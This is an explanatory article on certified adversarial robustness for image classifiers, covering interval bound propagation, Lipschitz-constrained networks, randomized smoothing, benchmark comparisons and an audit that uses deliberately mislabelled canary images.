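Take an image with only two values, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and an attacker who can change each by up to 0.1. The network has two hidden units and one score, which is positive for "cat":

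h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), s = h₂ − 2h₁.

Without an attack, h₁ is 0.1, h₂ is 0.9 and the score is 0.7. The interval calculation has three steps:

- The difference x₁ − x₂ starts at 0.1 and can move by 0.2 in total, so it lies between −0.1 and 0.3. After the maximum with zero, h₁ lies between 0 and 0.3.
- The sum x₁ + x₂ starts at 0.9 and can also move by 0.2, so h₂ lies between 0.7 and 1.1.
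- The score is lowest when h₂ is as small and h₁ as large as possible, which gives 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.1.

The score stays positive, so the answer is "cat" for every allowed change. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the general rule for larger layers. The new interval's centre is the old centre multiplied by the layer's weights, and its width is the old width multiplied by the absolute values of those weights.

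The intervals are usually wider than necessary. In the example, h₁ is largest when x₁ is high and x₂ is low, but h₂ is smallest when both inputs are low. An attacker can't maximise h₁ and minimise h₂ at the same time, and the true minimum of the score is 0.3. If the attacker could change each value by 0.15, the interval calculation would give a minimum of −0.2 and therefore no certificate, although the true minimum would be 0.1 and the answer would never change. In a deep network, this excess width builds up from layer to layer.

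Calculating the exact minimum is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every network. Verification programs start with approximate bounds and, where these are too loose, split the problem into smaller cases, which can take exponentially long. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) ran a leading verifier on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 73.55% clean accuracy. The network kept 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

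They then trained a second network of the same design to match the first network's answers and to keep its interval bounds tight enough to prove the correct label. The second network had 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.84% certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy is known to within one point. The two figures differ by only 0.1 to 0.4 points at 8/255 for three other interval-trained networks in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). But the second network's clean accuracy was only 53.69%, almost 20 points below the first's.

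### Limiting how fast the output can change

Designers can also obtain a certificate from a single ordinary prediction if they limit how sensitive the network is. A function is K-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance d moves the output by at most K times d. Suppose a two-class network with K = 1 switches labels when its score crosses zero, and it gives an image a score of 0.5. Any change to the image that alters the label must then have a length of at least 0.5. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces ten years of networks built this way.

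The limit for a whole network is the product of the limits for its layers, so small overestimates multiply. If the calculation overstates the limit for each of 20 layers by a fifth, it overstates K by a factor of 38 and shrinks the certified radius by the same factor. Designers reduce this problem by using orthogonal matrices, which don't change the length of the vectors they multiply.

Keeping matrices orthogonal during training used to take so much computation that most of these networks were small. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates the matrices with less computation. It also replaces convolutions with shifts that move parts of the internal image sideways, up or down, which preserve length exactly. Its largest ImageNet network has about two billion parameters.

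### Certified accuracy compared with accuracy under attack

The table shows some of the highest certified accuracies from recent papers, with Carlini and colleagues' 2022 results for comparison. SortNet is an earlier network with a built-in Lipschitz limit for l-infinity changes, and Melis and colleagues still list it as the best at 8/255. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Dataset and bound | Model | Clean | Certified | Work per certificate |
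|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | Melis and colleagues | 53.69 | 35.84 | Verification program |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84 | 40.39 | One prediction |
| CIFAR-10, l-2 0.14 (36/255) | LipNeXt | 92.7 | 81.7 | One prediction |
| CIFAR-10, l-2 0.42 (108/255) | LipNeXt | 92.7 | 55.8 | One prediction |
| CIFAR-10, l-2 0.5 | Diffusion smoothing, fine-tuned | 91.2 | 65.5 | 100,000 predictions |
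| ImageNet, l-2 1.0 | LipNeXt | 41.0 | 22.4 | One prediction |
| ImageNet, l-2 1.0 | Diffusion smoothing | 77.1 | 54.3 | 10,000 predictions |

LipNeXt's 81.7% applies only within a tiny bound. The largest change the bound allows, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, would alter each value by less than one step on the 0-to-255 scale. At larger radii, smoothing has higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt, but it needs far more computation and its guarantees have a small chance of being wrong.

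The 2022 smoothing results are still competitive. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75, the highest of the methods it compares, but Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned version had already reached 48.7%. Some recent progress has been in speed. The method in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) is 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion smoothing on ImageNet, though its certified accuracy is lower.

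Certified accuracy is furthest below measured accuracy under attack for l-infinity changes. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the leading RobustBench entry keeps 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, while SortNet has 40.39% certified accuracy. The RobustBench entry's clean accuracy is also about 39 points higher, so anyone who insists on a proof has to accept a much less accurate classifier. Because the two figures come from different networks, the 33-point gap doesn't mean that a third of the images have undiscovered adversarial examples.

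The gap is smaller for l-2 changes. On CIFAR-10 at a bound of 0.5, DiffPure with 50 draws per answer kept 77.65% accuracy under the strongest attack reported for it, 12 percentage points above the certified accuracy of diffusion smoothing. A better attack could lower DiffPure's accuracy but not the certified accuracy, so a designer who wants l-2 robustness gives up relatively little by choosing diffusion smoothing.

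### What a certificate still assumes

A certificate covers only the changes in its perturbation set. BRONet-L, a network with a bounded Lipschitz constant from the 2025 paper on block reflector layers, has 70.6% certified accuracy at an l-2 bound of 36/255. An l-infinity attack of 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 21.0%. The certificate still holds, because such an attack can have an l-2 norm 12 times the certified bound. Rotations, recolouring and other unforeseen changes are usually outside the set too.

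The code and arithmetic also have to be correct. Proofs assume exact numbers, but computers round them. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) cites 2021 work by Jia and Rinard that exploited rounding errors to violate certificates. LipNeXt's certificate assumes K = 1, which holds only as closely as the stored matrices are orthogonal. Its training uses an approximation that slowly makes them less orthogonal, and the program corrects them once per pass over the data.

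Smoothing relies on sampling, so its certificates can be wrong. At the usual setting, each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being false, so a test on 10,000 images may produce up to ten false certificates on average. With noise of 0.25 and 100,000 copies, making this chance a thousand times smaller lowers the largest possible radius only from about 0.95 to 0.91.

A certified answer can also be wrong. A classifier that gives every image the same label can be certified against changes of any size, however often it is wrong. Researchers can exclude wrong answers from certified accuracy because they know the labels of their test images, but a user with a new image does not know its label. The user learns from the certificate only that the original image would have received the same answer, provided the attacker changed it by less than the radius.

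### An audit with deliberately mislabelled images

In November 2026, Jung and Szyller proposed a different check that applies to defences with or without certificates. They add canaries, which are images with deliberately wrong labels, to the training data. For each defence, they trained a reference model on unmodified data and used it to find images likely to lie close to a decision boundary. They relabelled 500 images, or 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, each with the wrong class to which the reference model gave the highest probability. Then they trained the defended model on the altered data.

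They ran the audit only on canaries that the new model had learned to misclassify. For each one, they used 20 steps of PGD to search for a change of up to 8/255 that would restore the true label. With Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, the model had learned 337 of the 500 wrong labels, and the attack restored the true label for 91.10% of them. An ordinary attack on correctly classified test images succeeded on only 36.82%. The canaries barely affected the standard test, where robust accuracy was 51.31% with them and 49.43% without them.

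Jung and Szyller conclude that standard tests miss systematic failures, but the two percentages measure different things. Suppose a canary shows a cat that the model has learned to call "dog". The other cat pictures in the training set teach the model that similar images are cats, so the wrong label probably applies only in a small area around the canary. The attack has to move the image out of that area, and the model then labels it correctly. This doesn't show how easily an attacker could make the model misclassify an ordinary picture of a cat.

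Their comparisons support this reading. When they chose the images at random instead of looking for fragile ones, the model learned only 67 of the 500 wrong labels, but the attack still restored the true label for 85.07% of those. Most of the gap between 91.10% and 36.82% therefore seems to come from the relabelling. The audit may be more useful for comparing defences. With TRADES, the attack restored the true label for only 64.29% of learned canaries, although TRADES was within two points of Mądry and colleagues' method in robust accuracy on the standard test.

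Jung and Szyller also audited a smoothed classifier and a network trained with CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with tighter ones. No attack restored a canary's true label within a positive certified radius. The certified radii were much smaller around canaries than around regular images, averaging 0.061 compared with 0.449 for smoothing, and about 2.3/255 compared with 11.7/255 for CROWN-IBP. With CROWN-IBP, about 4.6% of the audited canaries had a radius of zero. Small radii are appropriate for images whose labels an attacker can easily change. A successful attack inside a certified radius would have exposed an error in the code or arithmetic or, with smoothing, a rare sampling failure. However, the audit used only a 20-step search on about 400 learned canaries, so it was a light test of the software.
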